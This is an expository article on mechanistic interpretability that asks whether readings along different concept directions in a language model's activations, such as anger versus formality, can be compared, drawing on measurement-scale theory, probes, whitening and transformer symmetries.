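# Comparing the strengths of different concept directions in neural networks

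## What a reading along a concept direction is, and what "stronger" could mean

A concept direction is a vector that stands for a concept in a neural network, such as anger, deception or formality. Researchers learn it from example texts. To check a new text for the concept, they take the activation, which is the vector of numbers the network computes while processing the text. The reading is a single number that measures how far the activation extends along the concept direction. If the anger direction is good, angry texts have higher anger readings than calm texts.

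With directions for many concepts, researchers can take many readings on the same text. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), a study of conversation among AI agents, scored messages on 11 emotions and 241 character traits. Whether such readings can be compared with each other depends on what they measure. For example, a text with an anger reading of 8 and a formality reading of 5 is not necessarily more angry than formal.

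### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has an activation, a vector written h below. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the sequence of these vectors across layers a residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, so the vector at any point is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, studied four models whose activations have between 3,584 and 5,120 entries.

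In principle, the individual entries have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that interact with it, would not change the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for concepts in directions, which can involve thousands of entries.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks store concepts as directions. It holds for some concepts and fails for others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists sentiment and truthfulness among the concepts for which it holds. The days of the week are an exception, because some models arrange them in a circle. The survey concludes that any claim that a concept is stored as a direction has to specify the model, layer, concept and dataset. "The anger direction" is therefore shorthand for a direction at one layer of one model, learned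 from one set of texts.

### Two ways to learn a direction

The simpler method, the difference in means, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied a version of this to the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 stories about characters who feel that emotion. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Then they averaged over all the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions. Finally, they removed from each vector the components along which activations vary most on emotionally neutral text. The resulting "angry" vector pushes the model's output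 towards tokens such as "anger", "rage" and "fury". Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, repeated the procedure on six versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. In all six, the main axis of variation among the emotion vectors tracked human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is.

A concept direction depends on what researchers subtract as much as on what they average. The "angry" vector of Sofroniew and colleagues contrasts anger with the average emotion rather than with the absence of emotion. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses a neutral baseline. *Don't Ask* (2026) gives each concept two opposite poles, and the direction runs from the model's answers under one instruction to its answers under the opposite instruction. Readings along an anger direction of the first kind and a formality direction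 of the last kind would therefore compare a text with different baselines.

The other common method is to train a probe, a linear classifier that predicts a label from an activation. Tsatsos used logistic regression to train probes that classify requests as safe or unsafe. Training finds a weight for each entry of the activation, and the vector of these weights, w, serves as the concept direction.

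The two methods generally give different directions. A probe can give less weight to directions in which activations vary widely within each class, while a difference in means doesn't account for that variation. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built a series of directions running from one kind to the other. They used each direction to detect a concept and to steer the model, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations to change the output. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for detection was.

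A difference in means is also a different kind of object from a probe. It is a displacement from one point in activation space to another, while a probe is a rule for turning an activation into a number. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that researchers often treat the two as interchangeable because a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Using a displacement as a rule requires first choosing how to measure lengths and angles in the space.

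### From activation to number

A trained probe gives the score

s = w · h + b

where w · h is the dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results) and b is a constant that training sets. With a difference in means v, researchers often divide v by its own length to get a unit vector, v̂, and take the projection

p = v̂ · h

This is the distance that the activation covers along the direction. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is

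c = (v̂ · h) / ‖h‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of the activation. Rearranging gives

p = ‖h‖ × c

so the projection is the length of the activation times the cosine.

Suppose a tenant's third letter to a landlord about a broken boiler is formal but furious, and its activation at one layer, averaged over the letter's tokens, has a length of 80. If the activation's cosine with the anger direction is 0.1, the anger reading is 8. If its cosine with the formality direction is 0.0625, the formality reading is 5. Both cosines are several times larger than chance would typically produce, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude.

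Both readings contain the same factor of 80, so switching from projections to cosines leaves anger ahead by the same ratio. The switch can change the order when comparing texts, however. A second letter with an activation of length 40 and an anger cosine of 0.15 has a reading of 6, below the first letter's 8, although it lines up better with the anger direction. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether the length or the direction of an activation carries the concept. Across seven models and four datasets, probes did about as well on activations rescaled to length one as on raw activations, while probes given only the length performed close to chance. Practice varies even within a single paper, so it helps to check which quantity is reported. Sofroniew and colleagues, for example, define their emotion probes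 by projection but plot cosines for their main set of test prompts.

### Unit, offset and spread

As a simplification, suppose that a reading rises in a straight line with the strength of its concept:

reading = offset + unit × strength + remainder

The offset is the direction's reading on ordinary text where the concept is absent. The unit is how far the reading moves when the concept becomes one step stronger. The remainder comes from whatever else is in the text, including other concepts whose directions overlap with this one. Directions also differ in spread, the standard deviation of their readings over ordinary text.

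Offsets arise because activations do not centre on zero. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, built a searchable database of 26 million activations and subtracted the overall average from each one. Without this step, a large component with no particular content made the search return generic matches. A concept direction that points partly along that average will have a positive reading on almost any text. This may be relevant to a result from Sofroniew and colleagues. They wrote twelve prompts to evoke twelve different emotions and found that all twelve activated the "loving" vector, including one about a break-in and one about a colleague who steals credit. They see this as consistent with the model tending to respond with empathy. That may be right, but a positive offset on the "loving" direction would produce the same pattern. Distinguishing the two explanations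 would require readings on prompts with no emotional content.

The units of a reading are easiest to see in a trained probe. Tsatsos describes the score as the distance from the probe's decision boundary multiplied by the length of its weight vector w. Doubling w and the bias b doubles every score without changing any yes-or-no decision. The length of w depends partly on a training setting that shrinks the weights towards zero, so two equally accurate probes can give scores of very different size. Rescaling each direction to length one removes this source of difference, but the units still aren't equal, because a model may move its activations a long way for anger and only a little for formality. As one remedy, *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) uses the scores of each concept's own texts as that concept's reference level. Before scoring a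 text that helped build the concept's vector, it rebuilds the vector without that text, which would otherwise partly match itself and score too high.

The standard example of spread is in *ConceptBasis* (2026), which uses a model that handles both images and text. Its concept directions all have length one, but their readings vary by different amounts over the training images, so the method divides each reading by its standard deviation. Spread is easy to confuse with unit, but a large unit is only one possible cause of a wide spread. The concept may also vary a lot in the chosen texts, or the remainder may be noisy.

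These properties can decide which concept counts as stronger. Suppose that on ordinary text, readings along the anger direction average 6 with a standard deviation of 2, and readings along the formality direction average 1 with a standard deviation of 2.5. Suppose also that very angry texts usually have readings 4 above the anger offset, and very formal texts 10 above the formality offset. These numbers give the following results for the tenant's letter.

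| Measure | Anger | Formality | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reading | 8 | 5 | Anger |
| Reading minus offset | 2 | 4 | Formality |
| Reading minus offset, as a share of the usual rise on texts full of the concept | 0.5 | 0.4 | Anger |
| Reading minus offset, in standard deviations | 1.0 | 1.6 | Formality |

Nothing about the letter changes from row to row. The order flips three times all the same.

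### What kind of scale a reading is

The psychologist S. S. Stevens developed a vocabulary for this kind of problem in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which sorts scales by how much their numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose.

- On an ordinal scale only the order counts, as with the hardness of minerals, and any change that keeps the order is harmless.
- On an interval scale equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, but the zero is a convention, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, and one may replace x by ax + b with a positive a.
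- On a ratio scale zero means none of the quantity, as with length, and one may only replace x by ax.

As *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates it, the scheme's principle is to rely only on results that stay the same whichever legitimate set of numbers one uses. Not everyone accepts the scheme as a guide to data analysis. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, criticise its use in the design of statistical software. Their criticism does not affect the algebraic fact needed here, that some comparisons still hold after a change of zero or unit and others do not.

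It is not obvious which type of scale a reading belongs to. The projection is a length with a meaningful zero, which occurs when the activation is at right angles to the direction. But nobody observes the strength of anger directly, and *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that the choice of scale for such hidden quantities is arbitrary. A partial check is possible when two instruments measure the same thing. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which is about tests of machine ability, points out that two ratio scales for one quantity should be proportional, with no offset, as kelvin and rankine are. One could compare two anger directions from different sets of stories in the same way.

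Stevens dealt with one scale at a time. Two quantities can each be measured on a ratio scale and still not be comparable with each other. For example, if a plank is three metres long and weighs two kilograms, it doesn't follow that its length is greater than its weight.

### Four comparisons that are easy to confuse

The least demanding comparison uses one direction on several texts, for example to judge whether a tenant's letter is angrier than their previous one. This needs only an ordinal scale. The offset cancels because it is the same for both letters, and the unit doesn't affect which reading is higher, so the answer is sound as long as the remainder stays roughly constant. We need an interval scale to claim that anger rose more between the first and second letters than between the second and third, and a ratio scale to call one letter twice as angry as another.

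One can also compare changes along two directions. Suppose the tenant rewrites the letter, and the anger reading falls from 8 to 5 while the formality reading rises from 5 to 7. To say whether the anger changed more than the formality, one needs both readings to be on interval scales with a common unit. The scales do not need a common zero, because subtracting the old reading from the new one cancels each scale's offset.

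Ranking two directions on a single text is harder because their offsets and units don't cancel. The ranking needs only an ordinal scale, but levels of anger and formality must both be on that scale. If readings follow the straight-line formula above, the raw numbers are guaranteed to rank the strengths correctly only when the two directions have the same offset and the same unit. Saying that the letter is 1.6 times as angry as it is formal would also require the shared scale to be a ratio scale.

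Finally, researchers compare readings for one concept across layers or models. The concept has the same name in each, but the vector and the space around it differ. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that activation length grows exponentially with depth in every model tested, and at different rates even within one model family. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports activation lengths of about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24 of a two-billion-parameter model. At those lengths, an activation with a cosine of 0.1 to some direction would have a reading of 7.5 at layer 22 and nearly 19 at layer 24. The gap between model families can be far larger. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average variance per dimension within a class of texts was about 0.01 in a Llama model from Meta and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model, or standard deviations of roughly 0.1 and 60 to 80.

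Work on steering has partly adapted to this. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the strength of a steering vector as a fraction of the activation's length, so that a given setting produces the same relative push at every layer and in every model. Dividing readings by activation length adjusts them in the same way, but their offsets and spreads can still differ. Equal vector lengths are also not enough to carry a direction from one layer to the next. Yao and colleagues argue that this takes an explicit map between the two spaces. Comparing the numbers themselves requires a conversion for the zero and the unit, like the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit. These cases can be mixed in one collection of readings without it being obvious. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, the emotion directions come from a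 Llama model with 8 billion parameters and the trait directions from a Qwen model with 32 billion, so ranking an emotion against a trait on one message compares across both concepts and models.

### Is the letter more angry than formal?

The running example is the simplest case of the third comparison. It uses one model, one layer, one text and two directions of length one, with readings of 8 for anger and 5 for formality. Even in this case, "stronger" could mean either that the activation contains more anger than formality or that anger has more effect on what the model writes next. Lee and colleagues insist on distinguishing the two, because a probe can find information in an activation that the model never uses.

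There are four main answers to what would make anger the stronger of the two:

- All readings at a given layer share one scale, because they are distances in the same space, so 8 against 5 is enough to put anger ahead.
- Each direction has its own zero and unit, so the 8 can be high or low only in relation to other anger readings, and the question of which concept is stronger has no answer.
- Readings become comparable after standardisation, and anger is stronger if its reading is more standard deviations above its average on a shared set of reference texts.
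- Readings become comparable through calibration against behaviour, and anger is stronger if a reading of 8 goes with more angry behaviour from the model than a reading of 5 does with formal behaviour.

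## The view that all readings share one scale

The simplest way to decide whether the tenant's letter is more angry or more formal is to compare its readings, 8 for anger and 5 for formality. Both are distances in the same space, so the letter is more angry than formal, just as someone who has walked 8 km north and 5 km east has gone further north than east.

*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) describes readings in these terms. Given a direction of length one and a stated baseline, the reading is a coordinate that tells us on which side of a contrast the activation lies, and how strongly. One can then write the whole activation as a sum:

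h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + r

Here each d is a concept direction of length one, each a is the amount of that direction in the activation, and r is the remainder. Every a multiplies a vector of length one, so the a's are all lengths in the same unit. If the directions are at right angles to each other and to r, each concept's reading equals its a, and the squared readings plus the squared length of r add up to the activation's squared length. The letter's activation has a length of 80, so anger accounts for 8²/80², or 1%, of its squared length and formality for 0.4%.

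These lengths matter to some extent in a transformer's own computation. Each later layer begins by multiplying the activation by matrices, so doubling the anger component doubles its contribution to the result of that step. Most models rescale the activation before each layer, but this divides every component by the same number, so the ratio stays 8 to 5.

However, a matrix can stretch some directions more than others. If a layer's matrix triples the formality component and leaves the anger component unchanged, 8 units of anger and 5 of formality become 8 and 15. Linear processing therefore makes the effect of anger proportional to its amount, but a unit of anger may still matter more or less than a unit of formality.

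Training may also favour ordinary geometry. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) analysed a simplified model of text in which hidden yes-or-no concepts determine the next word. They proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent (the standard training method) makes the vector differences for a given concept parallel and puts unrelated concepts at right angles. In the language model LLaMA-2, they found that the vector differences for separate concepts were almost perpendicular. This supports treating concept directions as separate axes. But their definition of a linear concept allows the difference between two words to have any positive length, so the result doesn't determine how long a step on each axis should be. They also warn that the conditions for right angles can fail in real models.

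### The unit in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to carry out the decomposition above on real activations. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The vector b is a constant. The coefficients f are zero or positive, and most are zero for any one activation. In the classic design, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the coefficients:

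‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Under this objective, doubling a dictionary vector and halving its coefficient lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Without a further rule, training could make the vectors ever longer and the coefficients ever smaller until the penalty had no effect. Designers usually prevent this by holding every dictionary vector at length one. Alternatively, they multiply each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its vector.

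With this convention, a coefficient of 8 means that a feature adds a vector of length 8 to the reconstruction. We can therefore rank features by the length of the vectors they add. But the same length can represent different amounts of different concepts. If the angriest texts have coefficients of about 20 and the most formal texts have coefficients of about 6, then 5 is a high value for formality, while 8 is a middling value for anger.

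The coefficients also depend on choices made in training. For a direction at right angles to all the others, the objective above is lowest when the coefficient is the true length minus λ/2. With λ = 1, lengths of 8 and 1 become coefficients of 7.5 and 0.5, so a ratio of 8 to 1 becomes 15 to 1. Designs that instead keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients avoid this distortion. A larger dictionary may split anger into narrower features, such as anger at companies and anger at relatives. The coefficients for the same letter will then change even though the model is the same.

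### Twelve prompts and twelve emotions

The best experimental support for comparing raw readings comes from the emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues extracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used the same procedure for all 171 vectors, with stories on the same 100 topics for every emotion. The main results use a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

This uniformity removes many differences between the vectors that have nothing to do with emotion. Subtracting the mean across emotions cancels anything the stories for all the emotions share, such as topics or narrative style. It also makes the 171 vectors sum to zero. Before any rescaling, their readings on any text also sum to zero, so a text cannot be high on every emotion at once. Each reading shows how far one emotion is above or below the others.

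The researchers also removed the main directions of variation in neutral text, enough to cover half the variance. This reduced some of the fluctuation from token to token, although the unprocessed vectors gave the same qualitative findings. Removing these directions does not necessarily give the emotions a common zero, because the directions describe variation around an average, and the average itself can still contribute to a reading.

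Each of the study's twelve test prompts suggests an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog died that morning (sad). In others, the user is watching the rain with a cup of tea (calm), has received an eviction notice (desperate), or has forgotten their mother's birthday (guilty). The researchers took the activation at the last token before the model's reply and calculated its cosine with each of twelve emotion vectors. The cosines that pair each prompt with its intended emotion stand out clearly along the diagonal of the resulting grid of 144.

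The grid shows whether "sad" is higher for the dead dog than for the cup of tea, which is a comparison along one direction. It also shows whether "sad" is higher than "calm" or "proud" for the dead dog, which compares several directions. If these vectors had very different units and zeros, a few emotions would tend to dominate every prompt and the diagonal would be hard to see. The strong diagonal therefore supports comparing emotions with each other when their vectors come from the same procedure.

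The test was fairly easy, though. Most of the prompts have one obvious emotion, and if its reading is far enough above the others, it can still rank first despite moderate differences in unit or offset. Prompts about betrayal or violation gave more complicated patterns, and there is no independent standard for which emotion should rank first there.

The "loving" vector was active on all twelve prompts, which raises a more specific problem. If its readings are offset upwards, "loving" could outrank an emotion that is really stronger, even though both vectors were extracted in the same way. Such an offset could easily arise because the vectors come from stories while the prompts are requests to an assistant. The average activation in a conversation may lean towards "loving" regardless of what the user writes.

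The result also gives little support for comparing anger with formality, since those two directions would still have different baselines. The study's other experiments don't support that comparison either, since they test whether the "afraid" reading rises with the dose of Tylenol and how individual vectors affect the model's choices.

### The causal inner product

A uniform procedure treats all the emotions alike, but it doesn't explain why ordinary length is the right thing to measure. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, address this problem for the last layer of a language model, where the activation determines the next token. Every token y in the vocabulary has an output vector γ(y). If λ is the final activation, the probability of y is proportional to

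exp(λ · γ(y))

Only these dot products affect the model's output, and training depends only on the output, so training does not determine the scale of each axis. Suppose anger lies along the first axis and formality along the second. If we halve the first entry of every activation and double the first entry of every output vector, all the dot products stay the same and the model writes exactly the same text. But the letter's readings for anger and formality change from 8 and 5 to 4 and 5, which puts formality ahead. Rotating the space would not cause this problem, because rotation preserves lengths and angles, but stretching changes them, so we need some further principle to choose the geometry.

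The proposed principle is that concepts which can vary independently should be at right angles. The construction has four steps.

1. Identify what it means for concepts to vary independently. Two concepts are "causally separable" if every combination of their values makes sense. Male/female and English/French qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English/French and English/Russian do not, because the output cannot switch to French and to Russian at once.
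2. Require the directions of causally separable concepts to be perpendicular.
3. Assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept says little about its value on a separable one. Learning that a word is French, for example, is little help in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman. This links the requirement to something measurable, the covariance matrix Cov(γ), which records how the entries of the output vectors vary together across the vocabulary.
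4. Replace the ordinary dot product of two concept directions u and v with the causal inner product, ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v.

The last step is equivalent to "whitening" the output vectors, which means subtracting their average and multiplying by Cov(γ)^(−1/2) so that they have a standard deviation of one in every direction. The activations are multiplied by the inverse matrix, so the model's probabilities don't change.

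One unit along any concept direction is now one standard deviation of the vocabulary along that direction. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" equal the activation's reading on the male/female direction times the distance between the two words, so a reading of 8 corresponds to log-odds of 8 between two words that differ only in that concept and lie one standard deviation apart. Stretching the space no longer changes the result, because the covariance matrix changes along with it. In effect, the method standardises readings against the vocabulary, counting each token once however rare it is.

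However, the causal requirement fixes only the angles between separable concepts, not their relative units, which we need to rank anger against formality. In a space of d dimensions, choosing an inner product means choosing d(d+1)/2 numbers. Requiring d concepts to be perpendicular determines d(d−1)/2 of them and leaves d free, one for each concept. Park and colleagues collect the free numbers in a diagonal matrix D and set them all to one, but state that they have no principle for picking a unique D. Changing the entry for anger from 1 to 4 would double every anger reading and leave the formality readings unchanged, and the two directions would still be perpendicular.

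The experiments mainly test the angles between concept directions. Across 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, including verb forms, capitalisation and translation, most pairs of directions were nearly perpendicular. The exceptions generally made sense, such as overlaps among verb forms and among languages. Moving the activation along the male/female direction made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but did not affect the choice between "King" and "king". None of the tests measures whether a text contains more of one concept than another.

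The construction applies only to the last layer, while researchers often take readings from the middle of the network. It also needs pairs of single tokens that differ in one concept. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, object that many concepts have no such pairs. For example, no single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue or a whole letter angry. They instead define a concept as a vector of length one in an idealised space, and try both the ordinary and the whitened geometry for that space. A vector of length one in the first geometry generally has a different length in the second, so the unit-length rule sets a scale only after someone has chosen the geometry.

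In a later paper from the same group, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) note that a direction alone has "no notion of magnitude", and they give each concept its own magnitude. In their idealised theory, all animal words have the same reading on the animal direction and all other words have a reading of zero, so "cat" is as much an animal as "dog". They estimated vectors for 593 noun categories in Google's Gemma model and divided the readings for each category by that category's magnitude. Words in the category that had been held back from the fitting then had readings near 1, and random words had readings near 0. These numbers can be compared across categories only because each category has its own unit. The method resembles the third row of the table for the tenant's letter, which measures a reading as a share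 of the usual rise on texts full of the concept.

### Does whitening create the right angles?

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha and colleagues (2024) argue that the geometric findings of both papers would appear almost anywhere. They applied the same method to emotion words and found that words for joy seemed perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The same pattern appeared for nonsense categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and for output vectors from an untrained model.

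Their explanation is that whitening pushes the vocabulary vectors towards being perpendicular. If the space had at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, whitening could make all the vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy of categories would show the predicted right angles. Real vocabularies are much larger than the number of dimensions, but even random vectors in d dimensions have cosines of only about 1/√d, which is 0.022 for the Gemma model's 2,048 dimensions. Near-perpendicular directions are therefore weak evidence that the geometry reflects meaning.

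Kiho Park, the first author of both papers, replied that the critics' plot of joy and sadness had not included an estimated vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated from the critics' own word lists, their cosine was 0.22, about ten times the typical value by chance. Park also ran a stricter control that shuffled the output vectors among the tokens so that categories lost their meaning. Right angles still appeared at first, because each smaller category shared its words with the larger one containing it. When Park estimated the vectors from separate portions of the data, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones.

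Another possible reply is to look at the pairs of directions that are not perpendicular. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied 28 contrasts between languages in three models. They accept that whitening can make directions nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, but they found that the remaining overlaps follow known relationships between languages, a pattern that random noise would not produce.

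These replies show that the whitened geometry contains real information about meaning, but they are a weaker defence of the principle behind it. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) also finds the hierarchical structure "real and robust", but traces it to how often words appear near each other and concludes that concept directions do not need to be exactly perpendicular. The replies also do not address the free numbers in D. Whitening assigns a unit to every direction, including the direction for toasters, penguins and jelly, so having a unit is not evidence that a reading measures the strength of anything.

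Park and Veitch have since moved away from a single fixed geometry. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that distances should reflect changes in the model's output probabilities, which they cannot do in a flat space, where a step has the same size everywhere. For example, raising the log-odds of a word by 1 takes its probability from 50% to 73%, but from 99% only to 99.6%. In their account, the size of a small step depends on the covariance of the output vectors, weighted by their probabilities in the current context. If that is right, even the unit for a single concept varies between texts.

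### Who holds the view

Many researchers work as if readings shared one scale, but few, if any, argue for that view in full. Jiang and colleagues, and Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), come closest. They defend a common geometry for concepts but don't claim that equal lengths represent equal amounts of different concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues show the cosines for twelve emotions side by side and set each steering vector's strength as a fraction of the same average activation length. These are reasonable choices for vectors with a common origin, but the researchers don't argue that the emotions have equal units.

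Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, states that a direction encodes an attribute and "not its strength". But the method combines readings on many attributes into a single profile. For example, to test whether eagles are a kind of bird, it weights each attribute by its reading for "bird" and adds up the results. An attribute with a larger unit counts for more, whether or not it is more important to being a bird.

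Xiong does help this view by showing how to give many directions a common zero. Each attribute has its own threshold, but if the directions are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others), subtracting one suitable vector from every activation moves all the thresholds to zero. In the same way, a single subtraction could remove the offsets of both anger and formality, as in the second row of the table for the tenant's letter. This requires knowing each direction's offset beforehand, and it leaves the units unchanged.

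## The view that a reading compares only with others on the same direction

On the second view, the tenant's letter is angrier than one with an anger reading of 6, but its readings of 8 for anger and 5 for formality do not mean that it is more angry than formal.

Yao and colleagues give the main argument for this view, although they apply it to claims about representations in general. Many different settings of a network's weights compute exactly the same function. If a number changes between these settings, it describes the particular setting rather than the function, and so does any conclusion that rests on it.

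### A stretched axis

In a toy network whose activations have only two entries, anger again lies along the first axis and formality along the second. One text has the activation h = (1, 3), so its anger reading is 1 and its formality reading is 3. Suppose we multiply every weight that writes to the first entry by ten and divide every weight that reads from it by ten. If nothing else acts on that entry, the two changes cancel and the network gives the same output for every text. But the text's activation is now (10, 3). Along directions of length one, its anger reading has risen from a third of its formality reading to more than three times that reading.

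A probe can avoid this. Before the stretch, the weights w = (1, 0) gave the text an anger score of 1. Afterwards the matching weights are (0.1, 0), and 0.1 × 10 is still 1. More generally, suppose the new coordinates come from an invertible matrix A and a shift t:

h′ = Ah + t

The shift moves both ends of a displacement v equally and cancels, so v becomes Av. A probe has to give every text its old score, so its weights must undo A and its constant must undo the shift:

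w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw and b′ = b − w′ · t

When an invertible change of coordinates A stretches an axis, a displacement grows along that axis while a probe's weight on it shrinks. Suppose a probe and a displacement are both (1, 1). If A stretches the first axis tenfold, the displacement becomes (10, 1), the probe becomes (0.1, 1), and their cosine drops from 1 to about 0.2. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can convert probes into displacements consistently under all invertible changes of coordinates. Choosing an inner product allows a conversion, but it is consistent only under changes that preserve that inner product.

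The two probe scores therefore stay in the same order after the stretch, since the matching probes still give 1 for anger and 3 for formality. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) likewise notes that changing the coordinates changes the probe but not its score for each input. The order flips only if we reset each direction to length one in the new coordinates. However, probe scores still depend on training settings, and retraining might not recover the matching probe, because the usual penalty on large weights would now favour the first axis, where a weight of 0.1 has the same effect as a weight of 1 did before.

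The stretch can also reverse a comparison along a single direction if that direction is a difference in means. Take v = (1, 1) and two texts with activations (1, 3) and (2, 1). Their dot products with v are 4 and 3, so the first text scores higher. After the stretch, v is (10, 1) and the activations are (10, 3) and (20, 1), so the dot products are 103 and 201 and the second text scores higher. The matching probe would still give 4 and 3. So anyone who uses arbitrary stretches to rule out ranking anger against formality must also give up ranking texts by a difference in means.

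### What survives each kind of change

Yao and colleagues sort common quantities by how large a family of transformations leaves them unchanged. Isometries rotate, reflect or shift the space. Similarities can also multiply all lengths by a common factor. Affine maps include both, and can also stretch or shear the space in any invertible way.

| Largest family | Quantities that survive it |
|---|---|
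| Affine maps | The number of dimensions that a set of centred activations fills, the subspace they span, whether one subspace contains another |
| Similarities | Angles and cosines between directions, the main axes of variation, which activations are nearest neighbours |
| Isometries | Lengths and distances, the size of a steering vector, the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder |

The audit has no row for readings along a direction of length one, but the same reasoning applies to them. A rotation leaves the letter's readings at 8 and 5 if the directions rotate with the activation. Doubling all lengths gives 16 and 10, which keeps the ratio the same. A shift adds a different constant to each direction's readings, so it can change which concept has the higher reading on a text. It doesn't change the difference between two texts' readings on the same direction.

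The coefficients of a sparse autoencoder can stay the same under any affine map of the activations if the dictionary is transformed in the same way. However, rescaling the dictionary vectors back to length one then changes the coefficients.

Yao and colleagues don't discuss whether concepts can be ranked against each other, such as whether a text can be more angry than formal. They define two claims as comparable if the claims concern the same kind of object and allow the same changes of coordinates. Two differences in means from the same layer, one for anger and one for formality, would meet both conditions.

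They ask researchers to state which changes of coordinates they treat as harmless, and to check that their conclusions hold under those changes. The list must include at least every change that the architecture allows without altering the function the network computes. So how strong the argument against ranking anger and formality is depends on which changes a transformer allows.

### The changes a transformer allows

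Some networks allow the tenfold stretch. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out the allowed changes for several kinds of layer. One common kind uses ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the input of such a unit by ten multiplies its output by ten, and the next layer can divide by ten to compensate. One can therefore rescale each unit separately by any positive factor without changing the network's function, so the function does not fix a common scale for the raw outputs of two ReLU units.

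A transformer's residual stream is more constrained. Godfrey and colleagues point out that layers joined by residual connections must all undergo the same change. The change must also be compatible with the normalisation step before each layer. In Llama and Qwen models, this step is RMSNorm, which divides the activation by the root mean square of its entries.

With RMSNorm, no fixed adjustment of the weights can undo the stretch, because the correction needed varies from text to text. The activation (1, 3) has a root mean square of 2.24, so RMSNorm turns it into (0.45, 1.34). Stretching the first entry by ten gives (10, 3), which has a root mean square of 7.38. Even if the next layer then divides the first entry by ten, the result is (0.14, 0.41), which is 3.3 times too small. For a text with the activation (3, 1), the result is 9.5 times too small.

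Rotations don't have this problem because they leave the root mean square unchanged. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for compressing language models, uses this fact to rotate the residual stream without changing the output. *ARO* (2026) explains that all matrices that read from or add to the stream must be rotated together. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, also allow the whole stream to be multiplied by a single positive scale g, which each normalisation step removes.

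This scale has to be the same across the whole stream. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that rescaling only the token embeddings, or only the matrices of one layer, changes the model, because each activation also passes around the layer without being normalised.

If R is the rotation, the activation becomes gRh and a direction of length one becomes Rv̂. The new reading is

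(Rv̂) · (gRh) = g(v̂ · h)

Every reading changes by the same factor, so the letter's anger reading remains 1.6 times its formality reading.

Sweeney (2026) points out in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, however, that RMSNorm usually has learned gains, which multiply each entry by its own factor. If the gains stay in place, the only rotations and reflections generally permitted are those that reorder the entries and flip their signs. Merging the gains into the neighbouring weights permits the other rotations. Reorderings and sign flips also preserve the ratio of readings. When Sweeney applied the permitted changes to seven models, the output scores moved by no more than 0.00013. Independent sign flips, which GPT-2's normalisation does not permit, moved that model's output scores by 106.

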